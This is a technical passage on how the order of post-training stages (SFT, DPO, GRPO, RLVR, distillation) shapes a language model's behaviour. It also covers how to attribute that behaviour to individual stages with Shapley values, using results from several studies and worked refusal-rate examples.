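The researchers measured retraining noise only for party, using three seeds. At a single proportion, the typical standard deviation of amplification for Llama was 2.4 points with GRPO last and 2.0 with DPO last. Averaging over eight proportions can't increase that noise, so the 17.1-point difference between the orders is far too large for noise to explain. The same is true of Qwen's 11.5-point difference, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 1.9. For OLMo, the standard deviation was 8.7 points with DPO last, about twice the difference between the orders, so its result for party is weak evidence either way.

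However, only the last stage trained on the unbalanced answers, while every earlier stage used a balanced mixture. Swapping DPO and GRPO therefore also changed which method was applied to the unbalanced data.

The study's two-stage pipelines help to separate these effects. They also put the unbalanced data in the last stage, but there is nothing between it and SFT:

| Stages | Method that saw the unbalanced data | Average amplification |
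|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO | DPO | +16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | DPO | +12.9 |
| SFT, GRPO | GRPO | +8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | GRPO | +4.4 |

DPO amplified the imbalance by 7.7 points more than GRPO when each ran directly after SFT, which accounts for most of the average difference of 8.5 points. Adding a balanced stage in between lowered the score by a similar amount whichever method came last. The average difference therefore mostly reflects how DPO and GRPO respond to unbalanced data, and only a little of it comes from the order in which they ran.

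The averages hide differences between the models. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that a later GRPO stage has little variety to learn from. Their measure of confidence runs from 0, for a model that gives all options equal probability, to 1. On balanced data it was below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, close to the 80% and 95% cases in the two-option example. The amplification scores fit this explanation for Llama and OLMo, where putting balanced DPO before GRPO always reduced amplification. For Llama on party, it fell from +11.4 to +0.2. For Qwen, the same change increased amplification on all three attributes, so DPO's effect on confidence can't fully explain the results.

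The average difference between the two orders also depends on the test questions, and it shrinks to 1.4 points on questions that the training data didn't cover.

A cleaner comparison is available in another part of the same study. To see how stable the learned opinions were, the researchers trained 297 versions of Llama on the party questions and sorted each into a Republican, neutral or Democratic class by its final answers. The published list includes 27 pairs in which DPO and GRPO trade places and every stage keeps its own data, which was all Republican, balanced or all Democratic. In 23 of those pairs, both orders ended in the same class. These are the other four:

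| SFT data | DPO data | GRPO data | Result of DPO, then GRPO | Result of GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Balanced | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| Republican | Democratic | Republican | Democratic | Neutral |
| Democratic | Republican | Balanced | Democratic | Republican |
| Democratic | Republican | Democratic | Republican | Neutral |

All nine pairs that started from a balanced SFT stage agreed. The four disagreements all came when SFT had already given the model a strong preference and a later stage trained against it. In two of them, the model kept the preference DPO had taught it even though GRPO then rewarded the opposite answers. We'd expect this if the model rarely sampled those answers after DPO.

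These results are coarse because the Democratic class covers every model that sided with Democrats on more than 60% of the questions, so two orders can share a class and still differ by many points. Each pipeline also appears only once, and one result looks unstable. After Democratic SFT and Republican DPO, a GRPO stage on balanced data produced a Democratic model, while one on purely Democratic data produced a Republican model. With repeated seeds and exact scores, these 27 pairs would make a good swap test. For now, they suggest that order matters less for this behaviour than the amplification scores imply, and that it matters most when the stages conflict.

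### RLVR and distillation

The most striking evidence that a stage's effect depends on its starting point comes from a study that tested models mainly on mathematics. Acikgoz and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher was to write it. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-14B, which averaged 42.1% across six mathematics tests and one science test.

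They prepared the student in different ways and then ran the same kind of distillation for 200 steps:

| Preparation | Score before distillation (%) | Score after distillation (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 29.2 | +10.3 |
| 150 steps of SFT on the teacher's correct solutions | 33.4 | 35.3 | +1.9 |
| RLVR | 38.5 | 28.4 | −10.1 |

RLVR produced the strongest student, only 3.6 points behind the teacher, and distillation then wiped out the advantage. The student prepared with SFT started five points lower and finished seven points higher. (The unprepared runs had a shorter limit on the length of training answers, so the first row isn't a perfect match for the others.)

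Distillation kept shrinking the gap between the RLVR student's token probabilities and the teacher's, even as the student's accuracy fell. The RLVR student's probabilities had started much further from the teacher's than the SFT students' had, so imitating the teacher moved it far from what it had learned. This resembles the one-parameter model, where a later stage moves the parameter towards that stage's target even if the earlier value was better.

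Measured by checkpoint difference, distillation would gain ten points, gain two or lose ten, depending on what ran first. But the experiment only changes which stage comes before distillation and never runs distillation first, so it is strong evidence that the stages interact, but not that their order matters. Acikgoz and colleagues go further and describe post-training updates as naturally order-dependent. Another of their experiments offers some support for this. It used the same student and teacher but ran distillation before RLVR, and the final models scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, at least ten points above the 28.4% for RLVR followed by distillation.

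This swap is only approximate. The first stage always trained on one set of mathematics problems and the last stage on another, so swapping the methods also swapped their data, as in the opinion study. RLVR also ran for 260 steps when it came last, while distillation ran for 200. Three runs of distillation without preparation had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Nobody measured the noise for the two-stage pipelines, but it would have to be many times larger to explain a ten-point gap. Differences in data or training length seem more plausible as partial explanations.

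The researchers ran distillation first to compare it with SFT as a starting point for RLVR. They applied the same RLVR stage to several checkpoints from each kind of preparation. The two groups started at similar accuracy, with the SFT models slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled models had reached 38.5–43.1% and the SFT models 33.4–36.8%, so the worst distilled model beat the best SFT model.

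The evidence doesn't support the simple explanation that distillation helps by leaving the model's answers more varied, which would give RLVR more to choose from. The two groups overlapped in entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a model's token probabilities are, and some SFT models had higher entropy than the distilled ones but still finished lower. A developer therefore can't predict how the next stage will go just by checking entropy after the first.

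The ranking was the same for two smaller students. With Qwen3-1.7B, the distilled models finished at 26.7–27.5% and the SFT models at 23.1–25.7%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ranges were 20.1–21.5% and 18.7–19.6%. In both cases the distilled models were already ahead before RLVR began, so what happened during RLVR can't explain the whole final gap. The ranges cover different checkpoints from a training run, not repeated runs with new seeds.

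## When the order of preference-training stages can be ignored

In theory, some training stages can be reordered without changing the final model. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (first posted in December 2025 and since revised), Mélissa Tamine and colleagues prove this for sequences of preference-optimization stages. The theorem let them compute the Shapley values of nine sources of preference data with nine training runs, instead of the 511 needed to train a model on every non-empty set of sources.

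The nine sources come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has several answers with quality scores. Each source is a group of prompts with the same origin, such as shared ChatGPT conversations or questions built on a false premise. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer is used as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Each source gets its own training stage.

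### Why the effects add up

DPO changes a model's probabilities relative to those of its anchor policy. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $f$ be the change in log-probability:

$$f(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)$$

If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, the DPO loss for the pair is:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)]\bigr)$$

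Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its anchor. The anchor policy appears only inside $f$, so if the model is flexible enough to produce any $f$, the best $f$ for stage $i$ depends only on that stage's data and not on the anchor. We call it $f_i$.

A stage that reaches its exact optimum adds $f_i$ to the log-probability of each answer, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. If the next stage uses the resulting model as its anchor, it adds its own score on top. After all the stages in a set $S$, the total change in an answer's log-probability is:

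$$\log \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x,y) - C_S(x)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the finished model, $\pi_0$ is the model before any of these stages ran, and $C_S(x)$ is the constant. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every order of the same stages produces the same model.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time and complies otherwise, so its odds of refusing are 1 to 4. In stage A's data, labellers prefer the refusal in 80% of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, this stage multiplies the odds of refusing by 4. In stage B's data, they prefer the refusal in only a third of comparisons, so this stage halves the odds. The odds end at 1 to 2 whichever stage runs first.

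The result changes completely if the developer anchors every stage to the starting model. A stage's exact optimum is then the starting model plus that stage's own $f_i$, whatever model the stage began from. The last stage erases all the others:

| Anchor policy | Refusal rate after A, then B | Refusal rate after B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| The model each stage starts from | 33% | 33% |
| The starting model, for both stages | 11% | 50% |

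The second row behaves like the one-parameter model, where each stage pulled towards a fixed target and a stage trained to completion erased the effect of the earlier one. With re-anchoring, each stage instead moves the model by a fixed displacement. Real stages stop before they reach their optimum, so the difference is smaller, but anyone attributing behaviour to several DPO stages should first find out which anchor each one used.

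The two stages still interact, because their effects on the refusal rate don't add up even though the scores $f_i$ do. In the example, A alone raises the refusal rate from 20% to 50%, B alone lowers it to 11%, and both together give 33%. With the starting model as the empty coalition, the Shapley values are about +26 percentage points for A and −13 for B.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires each stage to reach an exact and unique optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every possible answer. Real preference data cover only a small fraction of possible answers, and the UltraFeedback sources have just one pair per prompt. When each pair has a single label, DPO's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows and never reaches a minimum, so the result depends on when the developer stops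 training. Tamine and colleagues ran their main experiments with IPO, a method closely related to DPO whose loss sets a finite target for the gap.

The preference pairs for a stage also have to stay the same wherever it runs in the sequence. Some developers have the current model write new answers for each round of DPO. Earlier stages then change the data for later ones, so $f_i$ is no longer fixed.

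*TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that developers who run DPO in several rounds typically re-anchor, using the model from one round as the anchor for the next. It warns that noisy labels in one round distort the next round's anchor, and that these errors can grow as the rounds continue. In the theorem, a bad stage adds a bad term of fixed size to the sum, so growing errors would be a sign that training no longer met the theorem's assumptions.

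The loss must depend on the model only through its log-probabilities relative to the anchor. DPO and IPO meet this condition, but SFT doesn't, because its loss has no anchor. At the exact optimum of the SFT loss, the model reproduces the distribution of the example answers, whatever the earlier stages did.

If an RL stage has a fixed reward and a penalty for drifting from the model it started with, its exact optimum has the same form as DPO's. In theory, a sequence of such stages would therefore also give the same result in any order. In practice, the order may matter, because some RL recipes leave out the penalty and an RL stage can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Tamine and colleagues' experiments include no RL stages.

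### Nine models instead of 511

The theorem lets a developer work out how any coalition's model would score an answer without training that model. Let $\pi_i$ be the model trained on source $i$ alone. The rebuilt score for a set of sources $S$ is:

$$\hat{s}_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

At the exact optimum, the rebuilt score differs from $\log \pi_S(y \mid x)$ only by an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it ranks the answers exactly as the trained model would.

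These scores apply only to complete answers. Writing a new answer requires next-token probabilities, and calculating those from the scores requires summing over every possible continuation. In an earlier version of the study, Tamine and colleagues combined the models' next-token probabilities directly and generated text from the result. In the revised version, they show that this shortcut is generally wrong. Instead, they sample 16 short answers to each prompt from the starting model. For each coalition, they select the answer with the highest rebuilt score and grade it with reward models, and the average grade is the coalition's worth.

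This makes the method a poor fit for some safety questions. If the starting model never produces a harmful answer in its 16 attempts, that answer can't affect any coalition's worth, even if training made it common.

The earlier version gives an idea of what the valuations look like, although they rely on the abandoned shortcut. For SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters, the shared ChatGPT conversations had the highest Shapley value for helpfulness and the lowest for harmlessness. All nine sources had negative values for harmlessness. As a check, the researchers trained new models on the three sources with the highest values for each quality:

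| How they chose the three sources | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Shapley values for helpfulness | −0.382 | 0.316 |
| Highest Shapley values for harmlessness | −0.393 | 0.363 |
| At random (average of three selections) | −0.402 | 0.346 |

Each selection did best on the quality that guided it, beating the random selections by about 1.4 standard deviations in both cases. Tamine and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because they had only three random selections for comparison.

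### The order test

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested how much order matters in practice. They trained four small models (SmolLM, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini) with re-anchored IPO on three sets of sources: one of three, one of six and all nine. They trained each model on each set in three different orders.

They compared the resulting models on 512 preference pairs held out of training. For each pair, they calculated the preference gap, which is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference between their gaps. To measure retraining noise, they trained one order three times with different random seeds and averaged the distances between those runs. The retraining-noise ratio is the distance between two orders divided by this noise.

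The ratio never exceeded 2 for any model, set of sources or pair of orders. The researchers repeated the test with DPO on the two smallest models and again found order gaps about as large as the noise. They plot the individual ratios but don't list them. The rebuilt scores also differed from the trained models' scores by about as much as repeated training runs differed from each other.

A ratio of 2 can still include a real order effect. If order made no difference, the ratio should be about 1, because models trained in different orders also differ by ordinary noise. If the order effect and the noise are independent and roughly normal, a ratio of 2 means the order effect is about 1.7 times as large as the noise. The noise is also large enough to matter. For SmolLM with all nine sources, retraining changed the preference gap by up to 0.90 on average, enough to multiply the relative odds of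 two answers by about 2.5. Twice that distance would multiply them by 6.

The size of the order effect also depends on what is measured. The earlier version of the study compared the order gap with the change produced by training. For Qwen2.5, swapping two DPO sources changed the average preference gap only 15% as much as training did, but it changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens 66% as much. Some of that 66% is probably retraining noise, which this comparison doesn't separate out. Still, models trained in different orders can prefer nearly the same answers while assigning quite different probabilities to the text.

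A small order gap also doesn't prove that the theorem explains it. Tamine and colleagues compared sequential IPO on SmolLM with a single run on the pooled data. The two methods differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the retraining noise and ranked only 1.3% to 3.0% of the test pairs differently. The theorem doesn't predict such a small difference. If two sources expressed the same 80% preference for refusing, two re-anchored stages would multiply the odds of refusing by 16, compared with 4 for one pooled stage. The stages may have interfered so little because each changed the model only slightly, or because the sources contain different prompts. All nine sources also come from one dataset with one scoring scheme, which makes serious conflicts between them less likely.

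### Stages with conflicting goals

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, although they set out to study forgetting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference objectives, one after the other, in both orders, for four datasets. Every stage used DPO, with the model it started from as the reference model. Training updated only a small set of added weights.

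Their main score is the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the change in the preference gap since the starting model. If the theorem held exactly, the final margin would equal the sum of the margins that the two stages produce separately. Bhandari and colleagues don't make this comparison, but they report the numbers for it:

| Dataset and objective | Sum of separate effects | Final margin, objective trained first | Final margin, objective trained last |
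|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

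Every final margin is within 27% of the sum, which is close for stages that sometimes had opposite effects. But the differences between orders aren't always small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin was 3.7 points higher when harmlessness came first. Each order ran with only one random seed, so we can't tell how much of that difference is noise.

The comparison also shows why forgetting isn't evidence that order matters. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 when it ran after helpfulness training, which Bhandari and colleagues count as partial forgetting. But it lowered the margin by 0.508 when it ran first, so its effect was about the same in both positions, as the theorem predicts.

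### Rare behaviours

An average can hide large changes in individual answers. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs on PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training nearly doubled the average helpfulness margin, from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs on which the model had improved since the start fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

The problem is worse for rare behaviours. Suppose swapping two stages raises the log-odds of one dangerous answer by 20, which multiplies its odds by nearly 500 million. If this affects one of the 512 test pairs, the average distance between the models rises by only 0.04. The retraining noise for SmolLM was between 0.6 and 0.9, so Tamine and colleagues' test would not detect the change. A developer who wants to attribute a rare harmful behaviour should run the swap test on prompts that tend to produce it, and measure the behaviour directly.

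### When to ignore order

A developer can reasonably treat neighbouring preference stages as unordered if they meet these conditions:

- Every stage uses DPO, IPO or another loss of the same kind, and its anchor policy is the model it starts from.
- Each stage keeps the same preference pairs and training settings wherever it runs.
- A swap test on the behaviour in question finds an order gap no larger than retraining noise would explain, with enough seeds to detect a gap that would change the attribution.

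In a pipeline with SFT, three DPO stages and then RLVR, this would let the developer ignore the order of the three DPO stages, but SFT still has to come before them and RLVR after them. The swap test should include the RLVR stage, because RLVR could enlarge a small difference between the models it starts from. The theorem doesn't justify treating pretraining, SFT and RL as unordered, and the experiments with opinion data and distillation suggest that swapping different kinds of stages can have effects much larger than retraining noise.

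## Deciding what it means to leave out a middle stage

To calculate a Shapley value in the deployed order, a developer needs a score for every subset of the stages, including subsets with a gap in the middle. In the refusal example, one such score is the 20% for DPO without SFT. A developer who ran SFT and then DPO never built that model, so they would have to build it, and its score depends on how they run DPO on a model that hasn't been through SFT.

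With the other scores fixed at 10 for the base model, 40 for SFT and 80 for both stages, let $d$ be the score for DPO alone. The Shapley values are then:

$$\varphi_{\text{SFT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(40-10) + (80-d)\bigr] = 55 - \tfrac{d}{2}$$

$$\varphi_{\text{DPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(80-40) + (d-10)\bigr] = 15 + \tfrac{d}{2}$$

| Score for DPO alone (%) | SFT's value | DPO's value |
|---|---|---|
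| 0 | 55 | 15 |
| 20 | 45 | 25 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 15 | 55 |

If another way of running DPO alone gives 50% instead of 20%, SFT's Shapley value drops from 45 points to 30 and DPO's rises from 25 to 40. The ranking reverses once DPO alone scores above 40%, the score of SFT alone. In any two-stage pipeline, the difference between the two Shapley values equals the difference between the two solo scores, because the full pipeline's score cancels out. The ranking therefore depends on the DPO-only model, which isn't part of the deployed pipeline.

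### What DPO takes from SFT

DPO normally takes five things from the SFT stage: its starting weights, its anchor policy, its preference pairs, the format of its answers and a learning rate that suits the model. A developer who removes SFT has to replace each of them.

The starting weights are the easy part, since DPO can start from the base model. The anchor policy is harder. As the formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) confirms, DPO's exact optimum depends on the anchor and not on the starting weights. Suppose that every prompt in the refusal example has the same refusal rate and that DPO reached its optimum after SFT. It raised the rate from 40% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 6. With $\beta = 1$ and pairs that each contain one refusal and one harmful answer, the same data would produce these results without an SFT stage:

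| Anchor policy for DPO alone | Refusal rate at the optimum (%) |
|---|---|
| The SFT model | 80 |
| The base model | 40 |
| The base model, first trained on the preferred answers | 97 |

In the first row, the developer has skipped SFT but kept the SFT model as the anchor, so the finished model is the same as if SFT had run. The third row follows the advice in the original DPO paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), for cases where no SFT model is available. It adds a small SFT stage under another name and uses the preference data twice. (Real stages stop before the optimum, so a score of 20% for DPO alone is still possible.)

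The preference pairs can also carry SFT's influence. In the standard procedure, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and asks people which is better. Reusing those pairs trains the base model on answers it might never have written. Replacing them requires sampling new answers from the base model and collecting new labels, and both answers to a prompt may be equally useless.

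An RL stage depends even more on earlier training because it learns only from answers the model writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, describes a case where a short SFT stage on a few hundred examples was enough to give RL a mix of successes and failures to learn from. The prompts may also depend on the earlier stage, as they did in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage.

Developers usually tune DPO's learning rate on a model that has already had SFT. The same rate may change a base model too little, and DPO alone will then look weak because it is undertrained.

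The SFT model's own score doesn't measure how well SFT prepares the model for the next stage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that after identical RL training, models that started from stronger SFT checkpoints could score well below models that started from weaker ones. A developer therefore can't use the deployed pipeline's checkpoints to work out what the final model would have scored without SFT.

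### Five skip protocols

Five skip protocols are worth comparing, and each answers a different question about SFT:

| What the developer does without SFT | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Reruns DPO with its original data and settings | What would this recipe produce with one stage deleted? |
| Regenerates the preference pairs from the new starting model | What would the same procedure produce without SFT? |
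| Retunes DPO for the new starting model | How good a model could we have made without SFT? |
| Replaces SFT with neutral training of equal length | Did the content of the SFT data matter, or just the extra training? |
| Subtracts SFT's weight change from the final model | What is left when we remove that change? |

**Rerunning on the original data** changes the least, so it is the easiest protocol to describe and repeat. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses it for a critic, a model that predicts how well another model's answer will turn out, by skipping SFT and running the same RL procedure from the base model. The critic's final error was 0.056, compared with 0.051 with SFT, but the length of its reasoning fluctuated much more during training.

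This protocol can understate SFT's importance, because pairs sampled from the SFT model give the "no SFT" run some of SFT's benefit. It can also overstate SFT's importance, because settings that suit only the SFT model make that run worse. These errors may not cancel. The developer also has to say whether "unchanged" means the same anchor file or the same rule for choosing an anchor. For an attribution to SFT, it should mean the same rule, because the file contains the SFT model.

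**Regenerating the data** removes SFT's influence from the pairs, but DPO then trains on different data in different coalitions, so part of the difference between two coalitions' scores may come from the labellers or the quality of the new pairs. For RL, this protocol is close to the first one, because the model writes new answers anyway and only the choice of prompts might change.

**Retuning** is the right protocol for a developer deciding whether a future pipeline needs SFT, but it is hard to know when to stop. A longer DPO stage with a higher learning rate may learn much of what SFT would have taught, so the score partly reflects how much the developer searched for better settings. A fixed search budget for every coalition helps. Without one, hardware limits can determine the result. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), the SFT model trained for two passes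 over the data and the DPO model for only one, because the researchers ran short of memory and computing power.

**Neutral training** replaces SFT with another stage, such as the same number of steps on ordinary conversations without refusals. The later stages then start from a model that can answer questions, which avoids many format failures. But this protocol gives no credit for teaching the format, so it attributes behaviour to SFT's refusal examples rather than to the whole SFT stage.

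Neutral training is also hard to find. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that SFT on mathematics solutions lowered a model's average score on six unrelated tests by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the opinion study, adding a balanced stage before the last one lowered amplification by about four points. A developer should measure how the neutral stage affects the behaviour before using it as a baseline.

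### Subtracting a stage's weight change

The fifth protocol needs no training. If the developer saved a checkpoint before and after SFT, the difference between the two sets of weights is SFT's weight change, $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$. The final model is the base model plus the changes from each stage:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{SFT}} + \delta_{\text{DPO}}$$

Subtracting $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ leaves $\theta_0 + \delta_{\text{DPO}}$. But DPO produced $\delta_{\text{DPO}}$ starting from the SFT model, and it would have changed the base model differently.

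The one-parameter model shows the error. With stage B first and stage A second, the parameter moved from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Subtracting B's change of 0.5 leaves −0.25, which is outside the range between the two targets. But A's target was 0, so running A alone from 0 would have left the parameter at 0.

Subtraction also hides order effects. The model for any subset of stages is the base model plus a sum of fixed changes, so a swap test on these models would always give an order gap of zero, however much the order mattered in training.

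There is some evidence on how scores respond when developers combine weight changes in this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web search, online shopping and instruction following, in that order. They then averaged the weights of the four checkpoints. Each later checkpoint contains the changes from the earlier stages, so the average is:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = \theta_0 + \delta_{\text{maths}} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\delta_{\text{search}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_{\text{shopping}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta_{\text{instructions}}$$

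This amounts to subtracting part of each of the last three stages from the final model. With half of the shopping change removed, success on the retail tasks fell from 29.6% to 11.8%, about two-thirds of the way back to its level before that stage. With three-quarters of the instruction-following change removed, the score for following instructions fell only from 84.8 to 74.6, still far above the 41.3 it had been before that stage. The three subtractions were made together, so we can't isolate the effect of each one. But the scores don't move in proportion to the weights, so a developer who relies on subtraction should check it against at least one model trained without the stage.

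### DPO without SFT

Models trained without SFT range from normal to badly broken. Two studies report enough scores to compare DPO with and without it:

| Task and model | SFT alone (%) | DPO alone (%) | SFT, then DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, GPT-2 | 89.87 | 89.46 | 90.05 |
| Mixed reasoning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 34.5 | 38.6 |
| Mixed reasoning data, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.6 | 44.1 | 55.9 |

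The first row comes from *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026). Feng and Yang trained a 124-million-parameter model to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO alone came within half a point of SFT alone, even though they had tuned DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on the SFT model. They ran each pipeline only once and don't claim that the differences are significant.

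On this task, DPO needs very little from an earlier SFT stage. The model's output layer can only answer yes or no, so it can't get the format wrong. The preference pairs come from the dataset's labels, with the correct label preferred to the incorrect one. The two losses are also almost the same. If $z$ is the amount by which the model's raw score for the correct label exceeds its score for the wrong one, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and Feng and Yang's DPO loss, which omits the reference policy, is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. It would be surprising if one worked and the other didn't. We can infer little from this result about a base model that has to learn how to hold a conversation.

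The other two rows come from *When Inverse Data Outperforms* by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025). They built 1,000 reasoning problems by reversing the questions and answers in an existing set, then trained models on both sets together. Skipping SFT lowered the smaller model's average score on three mathematics and science tests by about 4 points and the larger model's by about 12.

The ranking of the two stages depends on model size. DPO alone beat SFT alone by 3 points at 7 billion parameters, so DPO would get the higher Shapley value there. At 14 billion, SFT would be ahead by 9.5 points. The smaller model's result is fragile because one of the three tests has so few questions that a single answer moves the average by about a point.

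Both of these models had already been through some SFT. Deng and colleagues started from models that had learned to follow instructions, and skipped only their own SFT stage. DPO ran for at most 200 steps at 1/600 of SFT's learning rate, so without the SFT stage, the model may have stayed close to where it started.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) compares several preference methods with and without an SFT stage. DPO alone often failed to beat a large SFT model and needed the SFT stage to work well. ORPO depended on it less. One likely reason is that ORPO's loss includes a term for imitating the preferred answers, so it does some SFT itself.

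### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The effect of skipping SFT before RL depends heavily on the task. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both methods, describes SFT as essential when the model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough successful answers. *ACLArena* reports both success and failure from the same base model. In separate runs without SFT, RL raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 6.5% to 25.8%, and its instruction-following score from 46.0 to 86.2.

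The same approach failed on search tasks, where the model had to call a search tool in a format it hadn't learned. As RL continued, fewer of its answers had a valid format and more ran past the length limit. Wang and colleagues therefore put an SFT stage before RL for both the search and shopping tasks.

The best-known model trained without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They applied RL directly to a large base model, with rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When the team trained DeepSeek-R1, they added a small SFT stage before RL. R1-Zero would therefore count as a working model in an attribution of mathematical accuracy but as a poor one in an attribution of readability.

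Bansal and colleagues tested how early in pretraining RL can work without SFT. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied different kinds of post-training to checkpoints saved during pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, RL alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL. On harder competition problems, RL alone was less effective than SFT, but it caught up when the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining.

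Their results also show that skipping SFT can change the sign of RL's contribution. They measured how often at least one of 32 answers to a question was correct. In their example, RL slightly lowered this score when it followed SFT but raised it when it started from the base model. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving it less to discover during RL.

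In these successful runs, the model often learned part of what SFT teaches from another source. Bansal and colleagues, like the DeepSeek team, rewarded the model for using the right format. A developer who adds such a reward only when SFT is missing has also changed the RL stage, and should report the result under the retuning protocol.

### Whether a broken model's score counts

Suppose the model trained with DPO alone produces only gibberish, and the test records a refusal rate of 0%. Using that score in the Shapley calculation gives SFT 55 points and DPO 15. This may not be a fair measure of what the model learned about refusing from each stage.

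One argument for using the score is that the failure is a real consequence of skipping SFT. In the glove market, a left glove is worth nothing without a right one. That zero is correct, and it is part of why the Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove credit for making the pair valuable. Similarly, if DPO can't work without SFT, SFT deserves credit for making it work.

Discarding failures also makes the remaining stages look more reliable than they are. Bansal and colleagues found that RL from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve the model for some random seeds, and they left those runs out of their main results. That is reasonable for testing whether RL can work so early, but an attribution requires the average outcome. If one run in four had stayed at 2% while the others reached 18%, the average would be 14%.

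The argument against using a broken model's score is that it may depend mostly on the test. Gibberish scores 0% on a test that counts explicit refusals and 100% on one that counts responses without harmful content. The two tests might agree closely on every working model, but they differ by 100 points on the model trained with DPO alone, which moves SFT's Shapley value from 55 to 5. The developer learns little from either result about how the model learned to refuse.

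Prompting can reduce the problem. Bansal and colleagues gave their base models eight worked examples before each question because those models couldn't reliably follow instructions. The examples show the format, so the score reflects mathematical ability more closely. But the team tested the trained models without examples. For an attribution, every model should get the same prompt, or some of the difference between two scores will come from the prompt.

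We think the broken score is legitimate for asking what would have happened without SFT, but misleading for asking which stage taught the model to refuse. A developer can answer both questions by sorting responses into refusals, harmful answers and invalid output, then calculating each stage's Shapley value for each share. The three shares always add up to 100%, so each stage's three values add up to zero. If SFT gets 55 points for refusals and −50 for invalid output, most of its contribution came from making the model's answers usable.

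### Declaring a coalition infeasible

The developer can also declare the DPO-only coalition infeasible and give it no score. The ordinary Shapley formula then no longer works, but some rules average only over the joining orders that remain possible. With two stages, the only such order is SFT followed by DPO, so SFT gets 30 points and DPO gets 40, the same as the checkpoint differences.

This choice greatly affects the result. Under the original protocol, SFT got 45 points, partly because it made DPO more effective. Treating DPO without SFT as infeasible gives DPO all the points for that improvement, even though the coalition was excluded because DPO needed SFT. Declaring a coalition infeasible avoids a meaningless score, but it can favour the later stage.

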